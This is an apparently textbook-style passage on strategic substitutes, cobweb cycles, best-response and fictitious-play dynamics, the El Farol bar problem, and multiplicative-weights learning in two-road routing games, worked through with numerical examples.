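| Own action | against 0 | against 1 | against 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −5 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | −7 |

The best response to 0 is 2, the best response to 1 is 1, and the best response to 2 is 0. The gain from raising one's own action also shrinks with each increase in the opponent's action. For example, the gain from moving from 0 to 1 is 2 against an opponent who plays 0, 1 against one who plays 1, and −5 against one who plays 2. The actions are therefore strategic substitutes under every applicable definition.

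If everyone plays 1, actions 0, 1 and 2 earn 0, 1 and 0, so playing 1 is the only best response and this is an equilibrium. If half the population plays 0 and the other half plays 2, action 0 earns 0, action 1 earns (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5, and action 2 earns (7 − 7)/2 = 0. Both actions being played are best responses, so this is an equilibrium too. The mean action is 1 in both cases, but everyone earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

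A population in which everyone plays 1 has the same mean as an equal mixture of 0s and 2s, but a player who chooses 1 does well against the first and badly against the second. Payoffs therefore depend on the whole distribution of actions, which no single number can summarize. Neither distribution lies above the other, because more people play 2 in the mixture but more also play 0. This couldn't happen with only two actions, because the share of players choosing one of them determines the whole distribution.

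The mean needn't be unique either. If we change one number in the table, so that two players who both choose 2 each get −14 instead of −7, everyone playing 1 is still an equilibrium, with mean 1. But there is now also an equilibrium with mean 2/3, in which two thirds of the population play 0 and one third play 2. There, action 2 earns (2 × 7 − 14)/3 = 0 and action 1 earns (2 × 2 − 5)/3 = −1/3.

Pairwise meetings don't undermine uniqueness if payoffs are linear in the opponent's action. If two owners meet at random and each gets a(1 − s·a′) − a²/2, where a′ is the other's fishing, the average over all possible opponents is the payoff in the running example, with the mean m in place of a′. In the original table, the payoffs for action 1 fall by 1 and then by 6 as the opponent's action rises, so they aren't linear. If we replace them with 6, 1 and −4, every payoff depends only on the mean. The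 best responses are still 2, 1 and 0, but action 1 now earns 1 against a half-and-half mixture of 0s and 2s. The mixture is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium left is everyone playing 1.

Wanyi Chen's *Population Games with Strategic Substitutes* (2021) studies games of this kind, in which players who differ from one another meet in random pairs and their actions are strategic substitutes. Earlier work treated similar situations as games with a single total, which Chen argues misses the effect of meeting in pairs. In the pairwise version the equilibrium need not be unique, and Chen gives three independent sets of conditions under which it is. The usual predictions about costs can also fail. A general rise in costs can't increase the total when everyone responds to that total, but Chen finds that when players meet in pairs, it lowers actions overall only if costs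 also become more dispersed.

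## Repeated best responses: when they settle and when they cycle

Repeated best responses may never reach equilibrium, even when only one equilibrium total exists. Suppose s = 2 in the running example, and every morning all the owners choose the best response to the previous day's mean. If the lake starts empty, the mean alternates between 0 and 1 forever, although the only equilibrium mean is 1/3.

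Starting close to the equilibrium doesn't prevent the cycle. If the mean starts at 0.3, its values on the following days are 0.4, 0.2, 0.6, 0, 1, 0, 1. Its distance from 1/3 doubles every day until the mean reaches zero, and then the mean alternates between 0 and 1 as before.

As long as some fishing is worthwhile, tomorrow's mean is 1 − s·m, while the equilibrium satisfies m* = 1 − s·m*. Subtracting the second from the first gives

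tomorrow's mean − m* = −s(m − m*).

Because of the minus sign, the mean moves to the other side of the equilibrium each day, and its distance from the equilibrium is multiplied by s. If s is below 1, the swings die out from any starting point. If s is exactly 1, they repeat, for example 0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 around an equilibrium of 1/2. If s is above 1, they grow until the mean alternates between 0 and 1.

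### The cobweb

Economists first worked this out for farm prices. Farmers must decide how much to plant months before they sell. Suppose they expect last year's price. After a year of high prices they plant a lot, the large crop pushes the price down, and the next year they plant little. On a diagram, the path of prices and quantities runs back and forth between the supply and demand curves and looks like a cobweb, so Nicholas Kaldor gave the theory that name in 1934. Umberto Ricci, Jan Tinbergen and Henry Schultz had each published a version in 1930.

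If farmers plant C more units for each unit rise in the price they expect, and buyers take B fewer units for each unit rise in the price they pay, then one extra unit of crop lowers the price by 1/B and next year's planting by C/B, so s = C/B. The market settles if supply responds less to price than demand does. *Cobweb Theorems with Production Lags and Price Forecasting* gives the classical condition in percentage terms, which is that the demand elasticity is greater than the supply elasticity. The two conditions are equivalent because both curves have the same price and quantity at equilibrium.

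The first real estimates were for potatoes, where the American economist Henry Ludwell Moore found a supply slope of 0.801 and a demand slope of 0.702, with prices and quantities measured relative to their trends (Poitras 2023, *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations*). Moore thought that such a market would return to equilibrium by itself, but Ricci pointed out that Moore's figures implied the opposite. They give s = 1.14, so any gap grows by 14 per cent with each harvest and nearly doubles in five. "The equilibrium, once broken, is lost forever", Ricci wrote, though he also showed that a slightly different supply curve would give steady or shrinking swings. A supply slope of 0.70 instead of 0.80 would have been enough, so the estimates were a poor basis for judging whether the potato market was stable.

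In *The Cobweb Theorem*, Ezekiel (1938) set out the converging, diverging and steady cases and extended them to crops that take two or three periods to reach the market. With a two-year lag, each harvest depends on the price two years before, so even and odd years form separate cobwebs. A full cycle then takes four years, but the condition for settling is still s < 1.

Ezekiel also warned that not all commodity cycles are cobwebs. In a steady cobweb, farmers make the same mistake every other year, so anyone who noticed could plant heavily after a glut and sell into the shortage. Under John Muth's 1961 rational expectations hypothesis, forecast errors can't follow such a pattern, so cycles have to come from accumulated random shocks. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) still treated the choice between these explanations as unsettled.

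### When only some players revise

Owners don't usually all reconsider on the same morning. Suppose a random share λ of them revise each day and the rest repeat what they did before. The new mean is (1 − λ)m + λ·b(m), and the same subtraction gives

new mean − m* = [1 − λ(1 + s)](m − m*).

The gap shrinks if the factor in square brackets lies between −1 and 1. It is always below 1, and it is above −1 if

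λ(1 + s) < 2.

For s = 2, the mean settles only if fewer than two thirds of the owners revise each day. With λ = 1/2 the factor is −1/2, and the mean goes 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and converges to 1/3. With λ = 1/3 the factor is zero, so an empty lake reaches the equilibrium mean in one day. With λ = 0.8 the factor is −1.4, and the mean ends up alternating between 0.125 and 0.625.

The condition also works for any other falling response curve if s is its greatest steepness. Where the curve is flatter, the factor is closer to 1 − λ, which is also between −1 and 1.

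The steeper the responses, the smaller the share of owners who can revise at a time if play is to settle. On the lake where the cost of a day's fishing varies from 40 to 80 between owners, s is 2. If costs vary only from 59 to 61, s is 40, and less than 5 per cent of the owners can revise at a time.

When the condition fails, the swings may still be small. If every owner's cost is 60, the response drops from 1 to 0 at x = 1/2, and the mean does not settle for any λ, except from special starting points. But if a tenth of the owners revise each morning, the number of boats overshoots 500 by at most 50 in either direction.

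Convergence can fail if the revising owners are not a random sample. Suppose the owners form two fixed halves that take turns revising. With s = 2 and an empty lake, the first half goes out and brings the mean to 0.5. The second half sees 0.5, for which the best response is 0, and stays home. The first half then also sees 0.5 and goes home, which leaves the lake empty again. The mean repeats 0, 0.5, 0.5 forever, although as many owners revise each day as in the case that converged. Under this rota, the owners who revise are always those whose choices are most out of date.

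Farmers can achieve the same smoothing by adjusting their forecasts gradually. In *Adaptive Expectations and Cobweb Phenomena*, Nerlove (1958) modified the cobweb model so that farmers correct their forecast by only a fraction λ of last year's error. The gap between the forecast and the equilibrium price is then multiplied by 1 − λ(1 + s) each year, as if a share λ of farmers had switched completely. With Moore's potato figures, the market settles as long as farmers correct less than 93 per cent of each error.

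### Adjustment without jumps

Now let the periods get shorter and the share who revise in each period shrink in proportion, so that each player still revises once per unit of time on average. In a short time h, a share h of the players replace actions that average m with the best response b(m). In the limit,

dm/dt = b(m) − m.

This is the best-response dynamic for the running example. It converges for every falling response curve, however steep. To prove this, let B(m) be the population's response to m, and suppose the current total is above m*. Because the response falls, B(m) is at most B(m*), which is m*. Hence

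dm/dt = B(m) − m ≤ m* − m,

so the total falls at least as fast as the size of the gap. If the total is below m*, the response is at least m*, and the total rises at least as fast as the gap. In both cases

|m(t) − m*| ≤ e^(−t) |m(0) − m*|.

Revising players always aim at the equilibrium or beyond it, but only a few move at any moment, and later ones respond to the updated total. The total therefore approaches m* from one side and never crosses it. At most 37 per cent of the original gap remains after one mean revision time, and at most 5 per cent after three. The distance |m − m*| falls along every path until the process comes to rest, so it is a Lyapunov function.

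Individual behaviour also settles if each player has a single best response that changes continuously with the total, as in the running example. After a while, almost everyone has revised their action while the total was close to m*, so their actions are close to the equilibrium action.

A steeper response makes this process faster, because players who see too many boats cut back further. In the running example, the gap shrinks at the rate 1 + s as long as fishing is worthwhile, so at s = 2 it falls to 5 per cent of its initial size after one mean revision time. When the owners are identical, the response is vertical and the lake reaches equilibrium in finite time. From an empty lake, every owner who revises goes out, and half the boats are on the water after 0.69 mean revision times. But when everyone revises at once, a steep response makes the whole population overshoot.

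### Acting on old news

The proof assumes that players who revise see the current total. Suppose they see it as it was τ ago:

dm/dt = b(m(t − τ)) − m(t).

Let y be the gap between m and m*. Close to the equilibrium, dy/dt = −y(t) − s·y(t − τ). To find the delay at which swings stop dying out, we can look for a swing that neither grows nor shrinks, y = cos(ωt). Substituting it and matching the cosine and sine terms on the two sides gives

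s·cos(ωτ) = −1 and s·sin(ωτ) = ω.

Squaring and adding these gives ω = √(s² − 1), and the critical delay is

τ = arccos(−1/s) / √(s² − 1).

For s = 2, this is (2π/3)/√3, or about 1.21 mean revision times. If owners reconsider once a month on average, the lake can settle when their information is 35 days old but not when it is 40 days old. If s is 1 or less, no such swing exists, and the equilibrium is stable whatever the delay.

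Suppose the delay is 2 and the lake has been empty for a long time. Until time 2, everyone who revises sees an empty lake and fishes one unit. The mean passes 1/3 at time 0.4, but nobody knows this yet, so it keeps rising to 0.87. Once owners see the crowd, they cut back, and those who revise between times 2.7 and 4.9 don't fish at all. By then the lake has been emptying for a while, but they don't know that. The mean falls to 0.07 around time 5, climbs back to 0.69 by time 7.5, and keeps oscillating.

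| Steepness s | If everyone revises at once | Share revising per period must be below | Rate at which the gap shrinks in continuous adjustment | Delay must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | settles | no limit | 1.5 | no limit |
| 1 | repeats | 1 | 2 | no limit |
| 2 | cycles | 0.67 | 3 | 1.21 |
| 5 | cycles | 0.33 | 6 | 0.36 |
| 40 | cycles | 0.049 | 41 | 0.040 |

The last row shows the lake with costs between 59 and 61. Owners there who reconsider once a month would need information little more than a day old to reach equilibrium. Continuous adjustment with current information reaches equilibrium fastest on this lake, but a short delay is enough to keep it from settling.

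Biologists have found similar limits in the replicator dynamic, in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how much better than average it does. *Hopf Bifurcations in Replicator Dynamics with Distributed Delays* (2017) treats two strategies and delays of uncertain length. Once the mean delay passes a critical value, the mixed equilibrium can give way to a regular oscillation that grows gradually as the delay gets longer. *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (2025) shows that a delay can destabilise the equilibrium only if the delayed response is stronger than the immediate one. This condition corresponds to s > 1 here, where the delayed response has strength s and the immediate one strength 1. In one example the critical delay is about 3.43, and simulated populations settle at shorter delays and oscillate at longer ones.

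Some delays do not destabilize the population. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* compares a delay that makes the population oscillate around its equilibrium with a maturation delay, where offspring join the contest only some time after their parents earned the payoffs that produced them. In an anti-coordination game whose equilibrium is an even mixture, the population with the maturation delay remains stable however long the delay is.

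### Reaching equilibrium by reasoning

Players might also skip the adjustment and work out what will happen. Guesnerie (1992), in *An Exploration of the Eductive Justifications of the Rational-Expectations Hypothesis*, asks when farmers can do this. Each farmer decides alone, knowing the costs and the demand curve. All are rational, all know that the others are rational, and so on without end. They learn only by reasoning, which is called "eductive" learning, a term from Ken Binmore.

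Suppose again that the price is 1 − s·m and that a farmer's best planting equals the expected price. Let s = 1/2. The price can't exceed 1, so nobody plants more than 1. Everyone knows this, so everyone expects a price of at least 1/2, and nobody plants less than 1/2. The price is then at most 3/4, so nobody plants more than 3/4, and hence nobody plants less than 5/8. The limits 1, 1/2, 3/4, 5/8 and so on converge to the equilibrium, 2/3. The cobweb path from empty fields goes through the same numbers, but here the steps are rounds of reasoning in what Guesnerie calls "notional time" instead of years.

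With s = 2, this reasoning does not lead to the equilibrium. Nobody plants more than 1, but a mean of 1 would make the crop worthless, so a farmer who expects that has good reason to plant nothing. A farmer who expects the others to plant nothing has good reason to plant 1. Depending on how many farmers hold each expectation, the mean can be anything from 0 to 1. Guesnerie proves that the farmers can reason their way to the equilibrium when C < B, the same condition as for the cobweb. When C > B, every price from zero to the highest that anyone would pay remains possible.

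Reasoning therefore works under narrower conditions than gradual adjustment. Guesnerie shows that reasoning succeeds exactly when adaptive forecasting succeeds for every weight on the latest price, including full weight, where farmers ignore all earlier prices. When s = 2, farmers reach the equilibrium price if they correct half of each forecasting error, but they can't find it just by reasoning about one another.

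The number of steps also matters. Each step multiplies the remaining range by s. If s = 1/2, ten steps of reasoning about one another's reasoning shrink the range from 1 to about 0.001. If s = 0.9, the same precision takes 66 steps, and few people would trust their neighbours to think that far. Guesnerie describes the farmers' isolation as extreme and the assumption about their reasoning as a strong form of collective rationality.

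Farmers have an easier task if they plant in two waves. Suppose half sow winter wheat and the other half sow spring wheat after seeing how much the first half sowed. The spring group is only half the market, so its members' best responses to one another have a steepness of s/2, and their reasoning converges if s < 2. Winter farmers can foresee that the spring group will settle and will partly offset any extra winter sowing by sowing less. The price therefore responds less to winter sowing, and each winter farmer's best response to the others has a steepness of only s/(2 + s), which is always below 1. The condition for the whole market is thus s < 2 instead of s < 1, provided the farmers are sure from the start that the price will lie in some range around the equilibrium. Guesnerie conjectures that with n waves the condition becomes s < n.

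Adding a second crop can stop markets from settling even when each would settle on its own. Suppose that wheat and corn markets each have steepness k, and that farmers can switch land between the two crops. Guesnerie's condition is that the cross effect of this switching, measured on the same scale, must be less than 1 − k. With k = 0.6 and a cross effect of 0.5, the condition fails. If wheat prices were high last year and corn prices were low, farmers plant more wheat both because wheat paid well and because corn paid badly. The two markets then swing in opposite directions, and the swings grow by a factor of 1.1 each year.

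If the supply and demand curves are not straight lines, supply may respond less to price than demand does only near the equilibrium. The reasoning then has to start from a range that everyone is sure the price will stay in. A government can provide one by promising to buy the crop if the price falls below a floor. Without random shocks, the promise costs the government nothing if farmers believe it, because the price never falls that far. When harvests and demand vary unpredictably, the government sometimes has to pay.

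### One path decides

When the farmers' reasoning succeeds, their game is dominance solvable. Roy and Sabarwal check for convergence in games of strategic substitutes by following a single best-response path from everyone's lowest action. This path converges if and only if the game is dominance solvable, which is also exactly when every adaptive process converges to the same equilibrium. Starting from everyone's highest action works equally well.

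*Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) defines a process as adaptive if players eventually stop choosing actions that only the distant past could justify. If all recent play lies within some range, players must eventually choose actions that are sensible against something in that range. They may respond to the previous day's play, to an average of earlier days' play as in fictitious play, or to delayed information, and different players can use different rules.

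Under strategic substitutes, the lowest possible play by others gives the upper limit on sensible actions, which in turn gives the next lower limit. A single path from the bottom is therefore enough to produce the lower and upper limits in turn, as in the farmers' example. Any adaptive process must eventually stay within each pair of limits, so if the limits meet at a point, every such process converges to it.

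Under strategic complements, a path from the bottom gives only lower limits, and finding the upper limits takes a second path from the top. In the search model with three equilibria, for example, a population that starts at either no effort or full effort stays where it started.

The limits also explain why a unique equilibrium guarantees convergence under complements but not under substitutes. Milgrom and Roberts prove that, under complements, the lowest and highest strategies that survive repeated elimination are both Nash equilibria, so they are the same if there is only one equilibrium. Under substitutes, the lowest and highest survivors are best responses to each other, as 0 and 1 are when s = 2, but neither has to be an equilibrium.

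Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni prove the corresponding result for a continuum of players whose payoffs depend on totals. If no two different totals are best responses to each other, players can reason their way to the equilibrium even when they hold different expectations and are unsure of them. If such pairs exist, reasoning rules out every total outside the range between the outermost pair. Suppose each owner has to fish at least 0.2 to feed a family, and s is still 2. Simultaneous best responses then alternate between 0.2 and 0.6. Reasoning rules out everything outside that range but nothing inside it, and every adaptive process ends up within it.

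The test covers the worst case among adaptive processes, so some of them may still converge when a game fails it. On this lake, for example, the mean approaches 1/3 if a random half of the owners revise each day.

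## Learning from experience: averages, regret and multiplicative weights

When s = 2, the lake keeps alternating between empty and full if owners respond only to yesterday's mean. Owners could instead respond to the average over all past mornings. George Brown proposed this rule, fictitious play, in 1951 as a way to compute the solutions of games. It also describes the behavior of a person who treats the past as a fair sample of the future.

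### Fishing by the log

Suppose s = 2 and nobody fishes on day 1. The average so far is 0, so everyone fishes one unit on day 2. That raises the average to 1/2, and the best response to 1/2 is 0, so nobody fishes on day 3. The average of 0, 1 and 0 is 1/3, the equilibrium mean. The best response to 1/3 is 1/3, so everyone fishes that amount on day 4 and every later day.

To see why the average lands exactly on 1/3, let A be the average after n days. The next day enters the log with a weight of 1/(n + 1), so

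new A = A + [b(A) − A]/(n + 1).

The average follows the same formula as the current mean in a lake where a share λ = 1/(n + 1) of the owners revise. As long as some fishing is worthwhile, each new entry multiplies the gap between A and m* by 1 − (1 + s)/(n + 1). With s = 2, the second entry multiplies the gap by −1/2, and the third closes it because its weight of 1/3 equals 1/(1 + s). The same happens if the owners fish any other amount from 0 to 1 on day 1.

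Convergence takes longer when responses are steeper. With s = 40 the equilibrium mean is 1/41. If nobody fishes on day 1, everyone fishes one unit on day 2, and then nobody fishes for 39 days. On day 41 the average reaches 1/41 and stays there.

The average converges to m* for any falling response, however steep, as long as actions lie between 0 and 1. Let the surplus be the sum, over all days so far, of each day's mean minus m*. If the surplus is positive, the average is above m*, so the next day's mean is at most m* and the surplus doesn't grow. If it is negative, the next day's mean is at least m* and the surplus doesn't fall. A single day can change the surplus by at most 1, so it stays between −1 and 1. After n days, the average is therefore within 1/n of m*.

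Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in Nonatomic Games, Part I*, describe fictitious play as a step-by-step version of the best-response dynamic, which converges however steep the response is. The steps 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, so an owner with a ten-year log hardly reacts to a bad week, and the average follows the dynamic's smooth path more and more closely. But the steps still add up to infinity, so the average can't get stuck halfway. Their sum grows like the logarithm of n, so the average makes about as much progress between days 100 and 1,000 as between days 10 and 100.

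### Accurate beliefs, terrible mornings

In the running example, play settles along with beliefs because the best response changes continuously with the average. On the lake where boats either go out or stay home, beliefs settle but play does not. Suppose 300 of the thousand boats go out on day 1. The average share is 0.3, so every owner expects a good catch and all thousand boats go out on day 2. The average is then 0.65, so nobody goes out on day 3, and the average falls to 0.43. Over the next three days it is 0.575, 0.46 and 0.55. It converges to the equilibrium share of 1/2, but the number of boats on the lake keeps alternating between a thousand and zero.

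The owners expect half the boats to go out each day, which is right on average but wrong every morning. Each owner loses 40 on days when all the boats go out and earns 0 on days when none do. That is an average loss of 20 a day, whereas an owner who never fished would lose nothing.

Differences between owners solve the problem. If the cost of a day's fishing is spread evenly from 40 to 80 across owners, the share who want to go out changes gradually with the average, and the share on the water also converges to 1/2.

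### The El Farol bar

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, posed a problem about people who all try to avoid the same crowd. Each Thursday, 100 people decide separately whether to go to the El Farol bar in Santa Fe, knowing how many went in earlier weeks. Those who go enjoy the evening if at most 60 people are there, and otherwise would rather have stayed home.

Any forecast that everyone shares will be wrong. If all 100 people expect an attendance of 40, they all go, and if they all expect 80, nobody does. So there is no correct forecasting method that everyone could work out and use.

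In Arthur's computer simulation, each person had several forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". As Zambrano (2004) describes it, each person acted every week on whichever of their own rules had been most accurate. Attendance kept fluctuating around 60. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Bar Problem* (2022), Arthur explains that if 70 per cent of the rules predicted more than 60 people for a while, only about 30 people would go. The rules that had predicted about 30 would then look good, and people would switch to them. According to Arthur's working paper, *Inductive Reasoning, Bounded Rationality and the Bar Problem* (1994), individual beliefs never settle, but the mix of beliefs converges to a stable pattern.

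Zambrano later treated the bar as a game and computed its mixed Nash equilibria, in which people choose at random whether to go. Arthur's forecasters produced attendance figures that resemble those of the equilibria, which explains why the series looks random even though the simulated decisions are deterministic. If 100 people each went with a probability of 0.6, attendance would typically be within about 5 of 60.

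In the simulation, the total stays near its equilibrium even when people disagree about the forecast. Disagreement helps, because people who use different rules don't all change their minds in the same week. On the lake, random revision also kept people from all changing their minds at once.

### Two roads and a learning rate

Computer scientists use the multiplicative weights learning rule widely, including in machine learning. A player keeps a probability for each action. After each round, the player multiplies each probability by a factor that decreases with that action's cost in the round, then rescales them to add up to 1. In the most common version, the factor is (1 − ε) raised to the power of the cost, where ε is the learning rate. If ε = 0.01, each unit of cost reduces an action's probability by about 1 per cent before rescaling.

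*The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) applies this rule to commuters who choose between two roads every day. Total traffic is N, and a share x takes road 1. A trip costs αNx on road 1 and βN(1 − x) on road 2, where α + β = 1. The two costs are equal when x = β, so this is the equilibrium share x*. All commuters use the same learning rate, and each morning they know what both roads cost the day before.

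The odds of taking road 1, x/(1 − x), are the simplest thing to follow. Each day multiplies them by (1 − ε) to the power of the cost difference, αNx − βN(1 − x), which simplifies to N(x − x*). If we write

a = N·ln(1/(1 − ε)),

then each day multiplies the odds by exp(−a(x − x*)). Turning the odds back into a share gives

new x = x / (x + (1 − x)·exp(a(x − x*))).

The number a measures how strongly the population reacts to a given imbalance. It grows with the learning rate and with the amount of traffic, because more traffic makes an uneven split more costly.

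The logarithm of the odds falls by a(x − x*) each day. Near equilibrium, a small change d in the share changes the log-odds by d/(x*(1 − x*)). A gap of d today therefore becomes a gap of d·[1 − a·x*(1 − x*)] tomorrow, and it shrinks if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. That requires

a < 2/(x*(1 − x*)).

This is the same kind of limit as λ(1 + s) < 2 on the lake, with a·x*(1 − x*) in place of λ(1 + s).

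Suppose the roads are identical, so that x* = 1/2 and the limit on a is 8. With a learning rate of 0.01, ln(1/0.99) is 0.01005, so the split is stable as long as N is below 8/0.01005, or about 796. Even with this small learning rate, the daily adjustments can be large. At N = 796, a road with everybody on it costs 398 more than an empty one, and one such day divides the odds of taking it by about 55.

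Below the limit, the split converges to x* whenever both roads start with some traffic. In *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (2018), Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues conjectured this for roads that differ, and *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026) reports it as a theorem.

As the learning rate and the length of each round shrink in the same proportion, multiplicative weights turns into the replicator dynamic. The log-odds then change smoothly at a rate proportional to x* − x, so the split always moves towards x* without jumping over it, and it settles for any amount of traffic. A road that nobody uses stays empty, though, because multiplying a probability of zero gives zero.

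### Too much traffic

When two identical roads carry more traffic than the limit, the share of commuters on road 1 ends up alternating between σ and 1 − σ from almost every starting point. With ε = 0.01 and N = 920, 20 per cent of the commuters take road 1 one day and 80 per cent the next. With N = 1,592, twice the limit, the shares are about 2 and 98 per cent.

This makes commuting much more expensive. On these roads the equilibrium is also the cheapest way to split the traffic, so an analysis of equilibria alone would find nothing to improve. Chotibut and colleagues show that the average cost, relative to the cheapest possible, is

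1 + (average of (x − x*)²)/(x*(1 − x*)).

At N = 920 this is 1.36, and at N = 1,592 it is 1.92. As traffic grows, it approaches 2, the worst possible value, because almost everybody takes the same road every day.

If the roads differ, enough traffic leads to chaos. Take x* = 0.4, a = 31 and a first day with 30 per cent of the commuters on road 1. The percentages on the first twelve days are 30, 90, 0, 27, 96, 0, 15, 100, 0, 48, 7 and 100. (The zeros stand for a few drivers in a million.)

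The proof of chaos uses the change in the share over three days. In that time, the log-odds change by −a times the sum of the three days' shares minus 3x*. In the example, the first two shares already add up to more than 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so the share must be lower on day 4 than on day 1, although it was higher on day 2. For a map of this kind, this guarantees a cycle that repeats every three days. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved in 1975 that a map on an interval with such a cycle also has cycles of every length. It also has an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close but never stay together. With x* = 0.4 and ε = 0.01, this argument proves chaos at any traffic above about 3,030. The split is stable below about 829.

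### Why the averages still come out right

The twelve shares above look erratic, but their average is 0.43, already close to the equilibrium share of 0.4. Chotibut and colleagues proved in 2018 that the long-run average always equals x*, whether the split settles, cycles or is chaotic.

The proof resembles the one for fictitious play. After T days, the log-odds equal their starting value minus a times the sum of the gaps x − x*. The log-odds fall when the share is above x* and rise when it is below, by less than a each day, so once they are within a of their equilibrium value they stay there. If they start there, their net change over T days is at most 2a, so the sum of the gaps is at most 2 in absolute value. The average share is therefore within 2/T of x*.

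So x* can be the average of a pattern that never comes near it. For example, on two identical roads at N = 1,592, a traffic engineer with only annual totals would see a perfect 50:50 split.

The same formula shows how multiplicative weights differs from fictitious play. Both respond to the whole history, but Hadikhanloo and colleagues point out that fictitious play responds to the average state, while rules like multiplicative weights respond to accumulated payoffs. Under multiplicative weights, a large imbalance on day 1,000 moves the commuters' log-odds as much as an equal one on day 1, whereas under fictitious play each new day moves beliefs less and less.

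### No regret

A player's regret is their total loss minus the loss they would have had from playing the best single action over the same days. A learning rule has no regret if the player's average daily regret falls to zero or below over time, whatever the other players do. Multiplicative weights has this property if the learning rate shrinks in the right way, which is a large part of its appeal.

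Players can have no regret even if play never settles. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins a dollar from the other if the sides match and loses a dollar otherwise. They go through the four combinations in turn, forever. Over each cycle, both players break even, and so would a player who always showed heads or always showed tails against the same opposing moves, so neither has any regret. A player who noticed the pattern could win every round, but regret compares a player's results only with those of fixed actions.

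Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) construct a more extreme case in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, with six players who have two actions each. Under the replicator dynamic, total regret stays below a fixed bound and the average of play converges to a Nash equilibrium, but play itself is chaotic. This requires three of the players to start as exact copies of the other three. In simulations with tiny differences between the copies, play left the chaotic region and ended up in various cycles rather than at an equilibrium.

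For a large population on two roads, regret is more informative. Chotibut and colleagues show that the commuters' average regret approaches N times the average of (x − x*)². If regret falls to zero, the split must be close to equilibrium on nearly all days. With a fixed learning rate and too much traffic, regret doesn't fall to zero. At N = 920, a commuter's average trip costs 313, while always taking the same road would cost 230. Each commuter loses 83 a day because commuters crowd onto whichever road was empty the day before.

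### Other learning rules

Chaos does not require the exponential form of multiplicative weights, since Piliouras and colleagues also find it under projected gradient descent. Under this rule, the share of drivers on a road falls each day by the learning rate times the difference between that road's travel time and the other's, and it stops at 0 or 1 if the change would take it further.

In their example, road 2 always costs 2/3. Road 1 costs (2/3)x up to x = 0.7, and beyond that its cost rises by 5 per unit of x. The equilibrium is x* = 0.74. When the share on road 1 is 0.1, road 1 is cheaper by 0.6, so with a learning rate of 1 the share rises to 0.7. Road 1 is then cheaper by 0.2, so the share rises to 0.9. At that share road 1 costs 0.8 more, and the share falls back to 0.1. The share therefore repeats every three days, which implies that there is chaos as well.

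The result also holds for regularized leader rules, in which players choose the probabilities that would have done best so far after a penalty for lopsided choices. Multiplicative weights is the rule with a penalty based on entropy. If the penalty is the sum of the squared probabilities, the rule behaves exactly like projected gradient descent as long as the share stays away from 0 and 1.

The average share in this cycle is 0.57, not x* = 0.74, because the long-run average is guaranteed to equal x* only if costs rise linearly. The cost differences in the cycle, −0.6, −0.2 and 0.8, do average to zero.

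Gradient steps work well if they are small. In the running example, an owner who changes their fishing by η times the slope of the payoff, 1 − s·m − a, moves a fraction η of the way to the best response. The equilibrium is therefore stable when η(1 + s) < 2, which here means a learning rate η below 0.4.

Piliouras and colleagues also show that the losses can be much larger if costs rise faster than linearly with traffic. On two identical roads whose cost grows with the p-th power of traffic, the average cost under multiplicative weights can approach 2^p times the optimum, or 16 times for p = 4.

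*Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) studies commuters who worry about rare disasters, such as a serious accident on road 1. The commuters share a belief q about how likely a disaster is. Each day, q moves a fraction k of the way towards a risk signal p₀ + p₁x, which rises with the traffic on road 1. The commuters then add cq to the road's cost, where c is larger if disasters are worse or commuters are more cautious.

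In equilibrium, a share (x* − c·p₀)/(1 + c·p₁) of the commuters take the risky road. If the roads are otherwise identical, p₀ = p₁ = 0.001 and c = 100, this share is 36 per cent instead of 50.

The belief gives the population a memory, so two numbers describe its state instead of one, and this makes new behaviour possible. A stable equilibrium attracts every path that starts with traffic on both roads when there is no belief, but Metaxas and Sapsis find cases with the belief in which cycles or chaos exist alongside a stable equilibrium. Whether the commuters reach the equilibrium then depends on where they start. The long-run average share still equals the equilibrium share.

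### Smaller steps and what they cost

All of these failures come from steps that are too large for the amount of traffic, so the obvious fix is to take smaller steps. Steier (2026), in *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games*, proves a general result for games with a potential function, a single function of everyone's actions that rises whenever one player improves their own payoff. The potential never falls if players use multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate below a limit that depends on how sharply payoffs respond to their choices.

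In another version of the rule, players multiply each probability by 1 − ε·cost instead of (1 − ε) to the power of the cost. In *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) proved that this version converges to a Nash equilibrium in every congestion game with a finite number of players, at any fixed learning rate that keeps the factor positive, if every player starts with some probability on every action. With the exponential version, two players choosing between two identical roads can cycle forever.

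But the factor stays positive only if ε is smaller than one divided by the largest possible cost, so players using the linear rule must scale their steps to the worst congestion that could occur. On two identical roads with N = 796, the largest cost is 398, so ε has to be below 0.0025, which rules out a learning rate of 0.01.

Such scaling makes people less responsive to the delays they experience. On identical roads, the split converges fastest when a = 4, which gives a learning rate of about 0.005 at N = 796 and 0.0005 at ten times that traffic. If the delay on one road is 10 units longer than on the other, commuters with a rate of 0.005 reduce their odds of taking it by 5 per cent, while those with a rate of 0.0005 reduce them by only 0.5 per cent.

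The choice of learning rate also matters if traffic varies. Commuters who tune their rate to N = 7,960 and then find only 796 on the road close a tenth of the gap each day, so they need about 22 days to close nine tenths of it. If they tune it to 796, the split becomes unstable once traffic passes 1,592. Piliouras and colleagues object that selfish drivers wouldn't know total traffic or the shape of the cost curve, and so couldn't tune their rates this way.

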